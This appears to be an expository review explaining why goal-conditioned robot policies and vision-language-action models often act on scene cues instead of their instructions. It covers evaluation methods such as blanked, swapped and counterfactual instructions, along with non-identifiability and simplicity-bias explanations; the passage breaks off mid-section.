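# Why networks read the goal from the scene when they are also told it: simplicity bias, learning order, gradient starvation and non-identifiability

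## Two sources for the same goal, and how to tell which one a network uses

A goal-conditioned policy is a controller that takes two inputs, an observation of its surroundings and a goal, which may be a written instruction, a task label or a picture of the desired result. Such a policy can learn many tasks at once, and a person can switch it between tasks by changing the goal input, provided that input affects what the policy does, but often it has little effect. When the surroundings in the training data already reveal the task, many policies learn to act on the surroundings alone, so they perform the same task in a given scene whatever instruction they receive. Most of the recent evidence for this comes from robots.

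Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in two kitchens, each with a drawer and a cup. In kitchen A the instruction is always "open the drawer". In kitchen B it is always "pick up the cup", and the cup is always to the left of the sink. After training, the robot does both tasks well. We then return it to kitchen A, where the cup is on the right, beside the stove, and tell it to "pick up the cup". Training included both this kitchen and this instruction, but never together. Does the arm go to the cup or to the drawer?

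### How such a policy learns

The usual method is imitation. A person steers the robot through each task a number of times, and the network learns to output the actions that the person chose. Each training example therefore holds an observation *o*, a goal input *g* and the demonstrator's action *a*. *The Ingredients for Robotic Diffusion Transformers* (2024) writes the policy as π(a | o, g), the probability of each action given both inputs. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's actions lie from the demonstrator's. In goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, the most direct form of the method according to the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), the loss is the error between the two actions. With a squared error and a network that outputs a single action π(o, g), it reads:

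L = average over all examples of ‖a − π(o, g)‖²

The gradient of the loss measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss formula includes the network's action but not which input led to it, so a network that opens the drawer because of the instruction has the same loss as one that opens it because of the wallpaper.

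Most of the robots in this literature run vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a VLA as a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web, that is then fine-tuned on robot data to output actions. It takes in camera images, an instruction and usually the state of the robot's joints, and most recent models for handling objects output a short sequence of future actions at a time. The original vision-language model can typically locate a named object in a picture, so the problem in kitchen A is unlikely to be that the network never learned what a cup looks like.

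### What the network could have learned

At least three computations would reproduce the demonstrations from the two kitchens.

The first is the scene route, in which the network picks the action from the observation alone. It relies on scene cues, which are features of the observation that occur with a particular goal in training, such as a background, a camera angle or a set of objects on the counter. When told to "pick up the cup" in kitchen A, a robot using the scene route opens the drawer.

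A robot could also use the instruction and still fail. The instruction shortcut maps the goal input to a memorised action or place, regardless of the current scene. In kitchen A, the robot reaches to the left of the sink, where the cup stood in kitchen B, and grips whatever is there.

The designers wanted the network to use the goal route. The goal input selects what to look for in the observation, and the goal and the observation together determine the action, so the arm goes to the cup beside the stove.

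In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the same three cases by where the gripper first closes: at the location of the scene's original task, at the place where the requested object stood in training, or on the object itself. A network may contain more than one of these computations at different strengths, so its behaviour can vary from trial to trial.

### Blanking, changing and crossing the goal input

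All three computations produce the same behavior on the training tasks, so telling them apart requires changing the input. The oldest test removes the goal input and measures how often the network still succeeds. If the robot in kitchen A still opens the drawer with no instruction, the scene suffices for that task. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) recommended making such ablations routine in visual navigation and question answering, after networks with only one type of input had beaten the benchmarks' own baselines and sometimes the full models. A stricter version trains a new network without instructions. *LangForce* (2026) got 44.6% success this way on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% with language.

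A blank test cannot establish that the full network ignores its instruction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A classifier that saw only part of the input was right on 70% of a standard test set, because the crowdworkers who wrote the examples had left telltale patterns in them. To test whether models with the full input also skip the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a simple model could get right from such patterns, and rewrote the context in 600 of them so that the correct answer changed. The full model mostly changed its answer too, which suggests that it used the premise even though it could have done fairly well without it. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the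 eight kinds of edit, and 42% for the eighth, from "neutral" to "entailment". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and found that the result depends on the task and the dataset.

The blank test can also mislead in the opposite direction. The network never received an empty instruction in training, so success may drop simply because the input is unfamiliar. A drop also doesn't show what the robot did instead. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave empty instructions to six trained policies in LIBERO-Goal, a part of the widely used LIBERO benchmark with ten tasks in one simulated kitchen. All six policies started moving in every episode, and five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Ordinary success scoring counts such an episode as a failure unless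 the completed task is the designated one.

A more informative test keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction to one that calls for a different action. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) starts the simulator and the robot in the same state under every instruction, so only the words differ between conditions. The new instruction has to call for a different action because rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores its instruction. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 92.0% of the time with paraphrased instructions but only about 25% of the time when the instruction named a new target. The policy uses the goal input if its action changes to match the new goal. If it can do the new task but still performs the old action, it isn't using the goal input, at least in that scene.

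A crossed test is a change of goal in which the new goal input was never paired with that scene cue in training, such as "pick up the cup" in kitchen A. Whether the pairing is new makes a large difference, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* when they swapped instructions in two parts of LIBERO. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten instructions belong to the same kitchen, so a swapped instruction is still familiar there. OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, completed the instructed task on 97% of swapped episodes. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so a swap produces a new combination. The same kind of policy completed the instructed task on only 0% to 1% of those episodes and did the scene's old task on nearly all the rest. Testing only on LIBERO-Goal would therefore have suggested that OpenVLA-OFT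 follows instructions.

In a crossed test, the tester has to record what the robot did, not only whether it succeeded, because a policy may follow neither source. On the LIBERO-Object swaps, π0.5 completed the instructed task 28% of the time, the old task 30% and neither 42%. The position of the requested object also matters. If the cup in kitchen A had been to the left of the sink, the instruction shortcut would have led the robot to it, and the robot would have appeared to use the goal route. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example of a shortcut in which the word "red" was paired with a downward motion in training and still triggered that motion after the red object had been moved to the top.

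### Counterfactual instructions in practice

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the most direct demonstration that robots fail in this way. It introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps the LIBERO scenes but assigns them counterfactual instructions, which are tasks that are feasible in the scene but that fine-tuning rarely or never covered there. The benchmark has 50 tasks in four groups. Fifteen name an object that had previously been only background, ten name a different object, ten are long tasks with new targets, and fifteen involve objects absent from fine-tuning. Each policy had 50 trials per task.

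Fang and colleagues measured contact and completion in each trial, both for the instructed task and for the scene's original training task. Contact means that the gripper touched the object in question, whether or not the task then succeeded, which separates choosing the wrong object from fumbling the right one. Completion is the usual measure of success. The table below gives the results in percent. The first two columns cover the ordinary LIBERO tasks, and the other four average over the groups of LIBERO-CF.

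| Policy | Success, normal instruction | Success, no instruction | Touches named object | Touches old target | Completes new task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | – | – | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

All four policies complete the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. The row for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, shows why the blank test is not enough. When the instruction names a different object, π0 still touches the old target more than twice as often as the named one. The blank test alone would suggest that π0 depends on language as it should, because its success falls to 18.5% without an instruction.

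Individual results vary considerably around these averages. OpenVLA-OFT does worst when the instruction names a different object, completing the old task in 97.6% of trials and the new one in none. π0 touches the named object in 70.9% of trials when that object used to be background. On the long tasks, X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, completes the new task more often than the old one (47.6% against 9.1%). These numbers seem to support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the failure comes in degrees and varies with architecture and training.

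To test whether the policies lacked the skill to do the new tasks, the team removed the old target from the scenes in the first group and repeated the same instructions. Average contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and completion rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. So in many of the failures, the policy could follow the instruction but did something else while the old target was there. Lack of skill probably explains some of the remaining failures, particularly for OpenVLA-OFT, which touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials even with its old target gone.

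The same thing happens outside simulation. Fang and colleagues put three identical white cups in front of a robot arm and fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When the instruction named the left cup, the arm went to the middle one in 8 of 10 trials and picked it up every time. When the instruction named the right cup, it did the same in 7 of 10. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, and the same imbalance in favour of Coke, it reached for the wrong can only once in 20 trials. Ten trials per instruction is a small sample. This is also not a pure crossed test, because the left and right cups each had one demonstration, but it suggests that the problem can appear even when the scene doesn't predict the goal perfectly.

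Contact with the old target shows that the policy did not go to the named object. It is weaker evidence about which shortcut the policy used, because the old target may stand where the named object stood in another training scene. Zhang and colleagues, who recorded places as well as objects, attribute many errors of π0 and π0.5 to the instruction shortcut. The evidence for the scene shortcut is clearest for OpenVLA-OFT. Zheng and colleagues independently tested it on LIBERO-Object and found that it lifted the old target in 90% of episodes with an empty instruction and in 94% with an instruction naming a new object, which it never lifted.

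An explicit goal input is useful partly because a person can inspect it to learn what an agent is trying to do, and edit it to change that. If the agent ignores the input, inspecting it gives the wrong answer and editing it has no effect. Jang and colleagues argue that a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and act from that representation, rather than leave its intent implicit in the network's weights.

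There are four main explanations for why a network that receives the goal in plain words would learn to take it from the scene, and more than one may be true. On the data view, the demonstrations don't determine what effect the goal input should have, because when the scene already determines the goal, a network that uses the instruction and one that ignores it fit the data equally well. On the simplicity view, going straight from scene to action is the simpler function, and trained networks tend to settle on simpler functions among those that fit. On the learning-order view, the network learns scene features before it learns to use the instruction, so it acquires the scene route first. On the gradient starvation view, whichever route the network learns first lowers the loss so much that almost no training signal remains for the other.

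## The data view: training cannot tell the two routes apart

According to the data view, the problem is in the demonstrations and exists before any network is trained on them. The training loss averages only over the combinations of observation and goal input that occur in the data, so it does not constrain what the robot would do with any other combination.

### New pairings do not affect the loss

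Suppose the observation fully determines the goal in training, so that g = f(o) for some function f. In the two kitchens, f(kitchen A) is "open the drawer" and f(kitchen B) is "pick up the cup". Pairs where g ≠ f(o) never occur in training, so changing any policy's output p(a | o, g) on those pairs leaves the training loss unchanged. For example, replacing p(a | o, g) with p(a | o, f(o)) everywhere gives a robot that opens the drawer in kitchen A whatever the instruction. Another change gives a robot that waves its arm about when someone in kitchen A asks for the cup. Both have the same training loss as a robot that picks up the cup when asked there.

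Li, Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for VLAs in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026). Their result covers every state in which the demonstrations leave no doubt about the instruction, and it holds for all the usual VLA training losses. They also point out that more demonstrations of the same kind do not help. If the robot opens the drawer in every episode in kitchen A, a thousand more such episodes add no information about the cup. The effect of the goal input is therefore not identifiable, meaning that models can fit the training distribution perfectly and still differ in how they respond to the goal input.

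A model with two weights shows this in numbers. Let the scene cue *s* and the goal input *g* each be +1 for the drawer task and −1 for the cup task, and let the correct action be +1 or −1 in the same way. The model's output is

a = w_scene · s + w_goal · g

In training, *s* and *g* are always equal, so the squared error is (1 − w_scene − w_goal)². It is zero whenever w_scene + w_goal = 1, and the data place no other constraint on the weights. In a crossed test with s = +1 and g = −1, the output is w_scene − w_goal, which can be any number even when the training error is zero.

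| w_scene | w_goal | Training loss | Output in the drawer scene when told to get the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 (drawer) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (neither) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 (cup) |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +3 (overshoots the drawer) |

The model is too small to contain the real goal route, because w_goal does not look anything up in the observation. But the problem with the data is the same for a network of any size.

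### Collinearity and overlap

Statisticians call the two-weight problem perfect collinearity. When two predictors always move together, a regression can estimate their combined effect but not how much each contributes. The theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data, has a matching requirement that *A Tutorial* (2025) calls feature coverage. The features of the recorded examples have to span the whole feature space. In the two-weight model that space is a plane, but the training examples all lie on the line s = g, so they do not span it.

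Causal inference has a similar condition, called overlap. If every patient with a severe form of a disease receives a drug, we cannot learn from the records how such patients would do without it. Estimating the drug's effect on them requires records of some who received it and some who did not. For a goal-conditioned policy, the goal input corresponds to the drug and the observation to the patient's condition. Overlap then requires p(g | o) > 0 for every goal *g* that a person may want to request in scene *o*.

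The closest formal version for policies comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*. Their agents learn by imitation and receive as goal input a return, the total reward that an episode earned. After training, a person requests a high return and the agent picks actions that went with it in the data. By Bayes' rule, the policy that such training aims for in state *s* is

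p(a | s, g) = p(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

If no recorded episode from *s* ever earned the return *g*, then p(g | s, a) and p(g | s) are both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and doesn't determine an action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore assume return coverage, meaning that the requested return has probability at least α in every state. They bound how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal one. This bound grows with 1/α and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so keeping the same guarantee when α is halved takes sixteen times as much data.

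This is a worst-case bound about returns, not instructions. A network may do better than the bound if it can generalise from one goal to another, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues allow for when the class of policies is small and well structured. But this generalisation has to come from the network, because the data don't supply it.

### When the scene almost determines the goal

Perfect redundancy is probably rare in large datasets, so the data view also has to cover the case where a few examples do separate scene from goal. In the two-weight model, let a fraction ε of the training examples be crossed, with the correct action following the goal input. The loss becomes

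L = (1 − ε)(1 − w_scene − w_goal)² + ε(1 + w_scene − w_goal)²

For any ε above zero, only w_scene = 0 and w_goal = 1 bring the loss to zero, so the effect of the goal input is now identifiable. But the pure scene route, with w_scene = 1 and w_goal = 0, has a loss of only 4ε. If 1% of the examples are crossed (ε = 0.01), this loss is 0.04, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

Information theory gives a more general limit. The conditional entropy H(g | o) is the average number of bits needed to specify the goal once the observation is known. The conditional mutual information I(a; g | o) measures how much the goal input adds to the prediction of the action beyond what the observation provides. It can be written in two ways:

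I(a; g | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, g) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, a) ≤ H(g | o)

The first difference is how much the goal input reduces the lowest loss a policy can reach, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action. The second difference gives the upper limit, because the entropy of a discrete goal is never negative. *LangForce* and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) both use this bound.

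If 95% of the scenes in a dataset allow only one goal and 5% allow two equally likely goals, then H(g | o) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits, so the goal input can lower the average loss by at most 0.05 bits. All of this benefit comes from the ambiguous scenes, where the goal input can lower the loss by a full bit by replacing a 50/50 guess with certainty.

*Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) compares six policies from a project that added Greek instructions to a VLA. Their losses late in training lay between 0.780 and 0.791, but their success with Greek instructions ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%, and the best of them in Greek had the highest loss. Someone who watched only the loss could not tell which of the six followed instructions. The paper infers that the optimiser cannot distinguish such policies either. That seems too strong, because training follows the gradient rather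 than the reported average loss, and the few examples that need the instruction can all push the weights in the same direction.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The paper compares a true goal with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. In its example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in one corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a situation distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

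Suppose distinguishing situations have probability α in training and β after deployment, all returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, training may end at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α.

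The agents in this theorem have no separate goal input, but the argument carries over if the proxy is "do whatever this kitchen is normally for" and the distinguishing situations are crossed episodes. If 1% of the episodes are crossed and training allows a shortfall of 1%, a robot that never uses its instruction is good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that such a policy no longer qualifies if training concentrates on the situations where the current policy falls furthest short. This requires the distinguishing situations to be available. They note that Theorem 1 shows misgeneralisation is possible but does not model which policy a network would learn.

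### An episode reveals its own goal

Scenes that allow several goals contain less evidence about the goal input than they appear to, because the ambiguity may last only for the first moments of an episode. Once the arm has moved towards the cup, its position shows the task. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) found that the estimate of a system that infers goals from demonstrations narrowed to the true goal as the system received more of the trajectory.

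Li and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in VLAs. They ran π0 and π0.5 on two LIBERO tasks that start from the same layout and differ only in which of two identical bowls the robot should fetch. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the task from the networks' image features, computed with an empty instruction. At the first step the probe could not, because the scenes were identical. By step 10 it was right 96% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5. The gripper typically closed on the bowl 27 to 41 steps after that.

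They also changed the instruction during the episode. When the change came at the start, the two policies fetched the newly named bowl in 80 of 80 trials. When it came 15 steps later, they did so in 2 of 80. On LIBERO-Goal, how late a change could still work depended on which part of the task the arm's motion had already revealed. π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 changes to a different object at step 20. When only the destination changed, it followed the new instruction every time up to step 40 and mostly failed only at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old place. This fits the data view well, since the instruction stops working at about the time it becomes redundant.

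Lack of skill may explain part of the failure, because ordinary demonstrations don't show an arm turning away from one bowl towards another, but it can't easily explain all of it. At step 20, the new instruction did not shift π0.5's planned motion towards the new bowl at all. *DeRail* (2026) found that policies generally did worse the later the instruction changed, though some were more robust than others. Many kept moving even when the new instruction was to stay still.

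Li and colleagues tested the data explanation by training π0.5 on episodes in which the task changes partway, so that the arm's position no longer reveals the instruction. After ordinary imitation training on these data, the policy succeeded on 85.2% of late changes, compared with 1.2% for the released policy.

The information bound is much tighter when the arm reveals the goal early. In the dataset with 5% ambiguous scenes, suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and the arm reveals the goal after 10. The goal input then matters in only 0.5% of training steps, so it can reduce the loss by at most 0.005 bits per step, down from 0.05.

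Xu and colleagues argue similarly that the instruction is nearly redundant. A demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction, so the language in a robot dataset is far less varied than the rest. Their argument also requires that images recorded under different instructions seldom look alike, which the probe results support for most of an episode. If the images from two kitchen tasks did look alike, even ten thousand of them would not be enough to tell which instruction was given.

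### Relabelled goals

Redundancy can also come from how a dataset gets its goals. Many goal-conditioned agents learn through hindsight relabelling, which *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) describes. The agent acts, and the method labels each state with the outcome reached there, which is often the state itself. It then pairs each state and action with an outcome from later in the same episode, and trains the agent to take that action in that state when given that outcome as its goal. Every episode becomes an example of reaching some outcome, even if the agent failed at its original task.

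Suppose a robot in kitchen A is told to pick up the cup but opens the drawer instead. Relabelling turns the episode into a correct demonstration of "open the drawer", but it also removes the only record that anyone asked for the cup in that kitchen. If the robot nearly always does the same thing in a given kitchen, the kitchen nearly determines the relabelled goal, however varied the original instructions were.

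The same quantity appears in Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis of relabelling, although they were not studying this shortcut. Relabelling blends the behaviours that the agent used for different tasks, weighted by the probability p(e | s) that it was pursuing task *e* in state *s*. This can make the learned policy worse when tasks share states but need different actions. The blending does no damage when the agent visits separate states for each task, because the state then reveals the goal and all the weights but one are zero.

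Relabelling can also give each scene more goals than it had before, if episodes branch out widely from shared starting points. This is because a single state can receive a different goal for each outcome that followed it. The effect depends on how much the agent's behaviour varied within each scene.

### Training without any instructions

*LangForce* reports three experiments with policies that never receive an instruction. The first is the comparison on simulated kitchen tasks mentioned earlier, from the RoboCasa benchmark, where the vision-only network succeeded almost as often as the full one. On LIBERO, each network trained on all four parts of the benchmark together, with these success rates in percent:

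| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

The 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal is about what a robot would get by picking one of the kitchen's ten tasks at random. *LangForce* describes the other three parts as having a single task per scene. This isn't quite true of Spatial, which contains the two bowl tasks that Li and colleagues used, and those share a layout. A vision-only policy can only guess between the two, which would lower its overall score by up to ten points and could explain the whole gap.

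The third experiment used BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot demonstrations. The vision-only network reached an action loss of 0.13 and the full network 0.08. The first loss is more than 60% higher, so the instruction did help to predict the actions, although *LangForce* calls the two losses comparable. The vision-only network almost never succeeded on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training images. *LangForce* takes this failure as its main evidence for the vision shortcut. But the ordinary policy built on the same architecture, trained with instructions, scored 55.2% there, so it did not learn the same thing as the vision-only network.

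Like the blank tests described earlier, these experiments show how well a network can perform from the scene alone, but not whether a network that receives instructions ignores them. *InstructMove* (2026) similarly warns that success in a test scene with only one salient or feasible target doesn't show whether the policy responds to its instruction.

Results from tests on full policies are more mixed. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated the LIBERO instructions into nine other languages. Success on LIBERO-Goal fell from about 98% to 6–17%, as expected, since the instruction is essential there. But success also fell on Spatial, from 97.6% to 49–64% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 97.8% to 68–75% for π0.5. Both policies did worse with a foreign instruction than the vision-only network did with none, so the words clearly affected them.

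That doesn't mean they used the words to choose a target, since unfamiliar text may simply disrupt a network. *Encoded but Not in Control* helps separate these two explanations. Random sentences lowered the success of all four policies it tested in every part of LIBERO it evaluated. For π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, replacing only the noun had a limited effect on Spatial, Object and Long and a larger one on Goal. So these two policies depended on a recognisable sentence almost everywhere, but the object it named mattered most where the scene did not determine the goal.

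*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reduces this kind of comparison to a single number, the "language share". It runs each scene with a familiar instruction from another task, still measures success at the scene's own task, and computes (correct − wrong) / correct. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time with the right instruction and 60% with the wrong one has a language share of one third. This is an upper limit on how much of the score needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also lower success by misleading the robot. The share differs between policies, which we would not predict from the demonstrations alone.

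### Undetermined does not mean unused

The non-identifiability argument proves only that the loss doesn't require the network to use the goal input. Several papers go on to conclude that the network will not use it, which doesn't follow.

*LangForce* makes the strongest claim. It argues that when the scene determines the instruction, the mutual information I(a; g | o) must be zero, and that this prevents the model "from learning any dependency" on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. But mutual information is a property of the distribution of examples, not of the function a network computes. For example, the two-weight model with w_scene = 0 and w_goal = 1 has zero mutual information on the training data, because the scene already determines the action there. Yet its output depends only on the goal input, as a crossed test would show.

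The paper's other derivation has the same gap. It uses Bayes' rule to argue that the full policy reduces to the vision-only one. This is correct for the instruction that normally goes with the scene. But the question is about other instructions, and for those the rule gives zero divided by zero, as it did for returns that never occurred.

Xu and colleagues correctly state that if H(g | o) is at most ε, the best vision-only policy has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy with both inputs. They then say that the visual shortcut "causes the final learned model to be" vision-only. But the inequality only compares the best losses of the two classes of policy, so it doesn't show which policy training will find. If anything, the loss slightly favours the policy that uses language.

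Their own remedy counts against this step. They first train a network to act from images alone, then add layers that take in the instruction. They argue that the network will use the instruction in the second stage because doing so can still lower the loss. But it can lower the loss by at most the same ε. If that is enough for the network to learn to use language in the second stage, the small size of ε cannot by itself explain why the network doesn't learn to use it in ordinary training.

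In the two-weight model with fully redundant data, the gradient is the same for both weights, so every training step changes them by the same amount. If both start at zero, both end at 0.5. Gradient descent therefore doesn't find the pure scene solution, even though that solution also fits the data perfectly.

Real policies give similar counterexamples. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction is essential only near the start of an episode, because by step 20 the probe of Li and colleagues could already identify the right task out of ten 69% of the time for π0 and 84% for π0.5. The instruction's average benefit per step must therefore be small, but policies trained on this benchmark do learn to follow it. In the bowl experiment, a new instruction given after the task had become obvious from the scene still produced about 40% of the required change in π0's planned motion. That was too little for π0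 to complete any of the 160 late changes, but a policy that ignored the instruction would have shown no change.

LIBERO-Object provides the clearest case. Li and colleagues told π0.5 to fetch the salad dressing at the start of an episode in the alphabet soup scene, and it did so in all ten trials. When they asked for the soup in the salad dressing scene, it succeeded in one of ten. The network and its training data were the same, and both instructions differed from the scene's usual task. The demonstrations don't determine which object the network will fetch in either case, so something else must have caused the difference.

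*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the inequality but fills the gap in the argument with a premise about how networks learn. It argues that the vision-only policy is simpler because it doesn't depend on the instruction, and that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action network is therefore biased towards it. The information bound doesn't support this premise.

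## The simplicity view: reading the scene is the simpler function

Xu and colleagues add the premise at the core of the simplicity view, that when the data fit both routes equally well, the network learns the simpler one. There is good evidence that networks can favour simple functions, sometimes to an extreme degree. Whether the scene route is simpler depends on how we measure simplicity and how much the training scenes vary.

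### Networks that ignore most of what they could use

Much of this work goes back to Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly and measured which ones a trained network uses.

In Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset, each example is a point with 50 coordinates that belongs to one of two classes. On one coordinate, all negative examples lie below zero and all positive ones above it, so a single threshold separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, or "slabs", so separating them takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. This number is one for the simple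 coordinate and four for each slab coordinate.

To find out which coordinates a network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which keeps the values realistic but removes their relationship to the label. They then measured the AUC, a score for how well the network ranks positive examples above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the AUC to 0.5, but shuffling all the slab coordinates at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's raw output scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a wide network trained with one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones.

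The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the slabs alone. Relative simplicity also matters, because networks trained on data with one five-slab coordinate and many seven-slab ones relied only on the five-slab coordinate.

The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their output. But the photographs alone would have been nearly enough, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits.

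In all these cases the features are equally accurate, as the two routes are under perfect redundancy. Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which the simple coordinate was right only 95% of the time and every seven-slab coordinate was always right. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate, and their accuracy on new data was 94% to 95%. Their training accuracy was higher, at 98% to nearly 100%, so they presumably memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs. A robot policy might likewise memorise a handful of crossed demonstrations and use the scene route everywhere else.

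Shah and colleagues prove that this bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise. The weights on the linear coordinate grow quickly, while those on the slab coordinate stay close to their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the result to any number of non-linear features, assuming an extremely wide network and features that are independent of one another within each class. They call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space. To test this, they combine the part of one image that lies along those directions with the rest of another image. If the output stays the same, it does not depend on the rest. They report that networks trained on ordinary photographs are also simple in this sense.

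None of these experiments includes a goal input. Each feature in them is enough to determine the answer, whereas an instruction like "pick up the cup" determines the action only together with the cup's location.

### How much data a complex function needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write a function down. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset, you could first send a function that predicts them and then send corrections wherever it predicts badly. A simple function is cheap to send but may need many corrections. For N examples, the expected cost that depends on the choice of function *p* is

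cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the description length of the function, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example compared with a perfect predictor. Since L is paid once and D is paid for every example, the better choice can change as the dataset grows. A complex function becomes cheaper than a simple one when N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as less than or greater than five. Colour indicated the correct answer in most training images but was less reliable than the digit's shape. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones. In a second set-up, each image had a watermark in its last column of pixels, taken from a bank of arbitrary patterns. The watermarks helped to predict the answer, but a network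 had to memorise each pattern to use them. With moderate amounts of data the networks used shape, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. The theory predicts that the switch comes later when the bank is larger. Across all their variations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

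If we apply the formula to goals, perfect redundancy makes D zero for both routes, so the simpler route stays preferable however many demonstrations we add. In the previous section's dataset, 5% of the scenes allow two goals, so ignoring the instruction adds 0.05 bits per example. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal route takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the scene route. The goal route then becomes preferable after 200,000 examples. If the arm's motion soon reveals the goal, so that ignoring the instruction adds only 0.005 bits per step, the switch takes two million steps.

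A robot's network that memorises what to do in each kitchen needs one entry per kitchen, just as it needs one entry per watermark, so the description grows with every kitchen. The goal route needs describing only once. If each entry takes 20 bits and the goal route takes 10,000, memorising is shorter for fewer than 500 kitchens. With more than 500, the goal route is shorter, even if every kitchen still reveals its goal. Training on more scenes could therefore help where training on more demonstrations in the same scenes would not.

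### When the bias is less extreme

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, on features whose difficulty and reliability he could set separately. Each feature is a parity: the network receives a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn. The transformers did better than the MLPs on unreliable features and worse on long ones.

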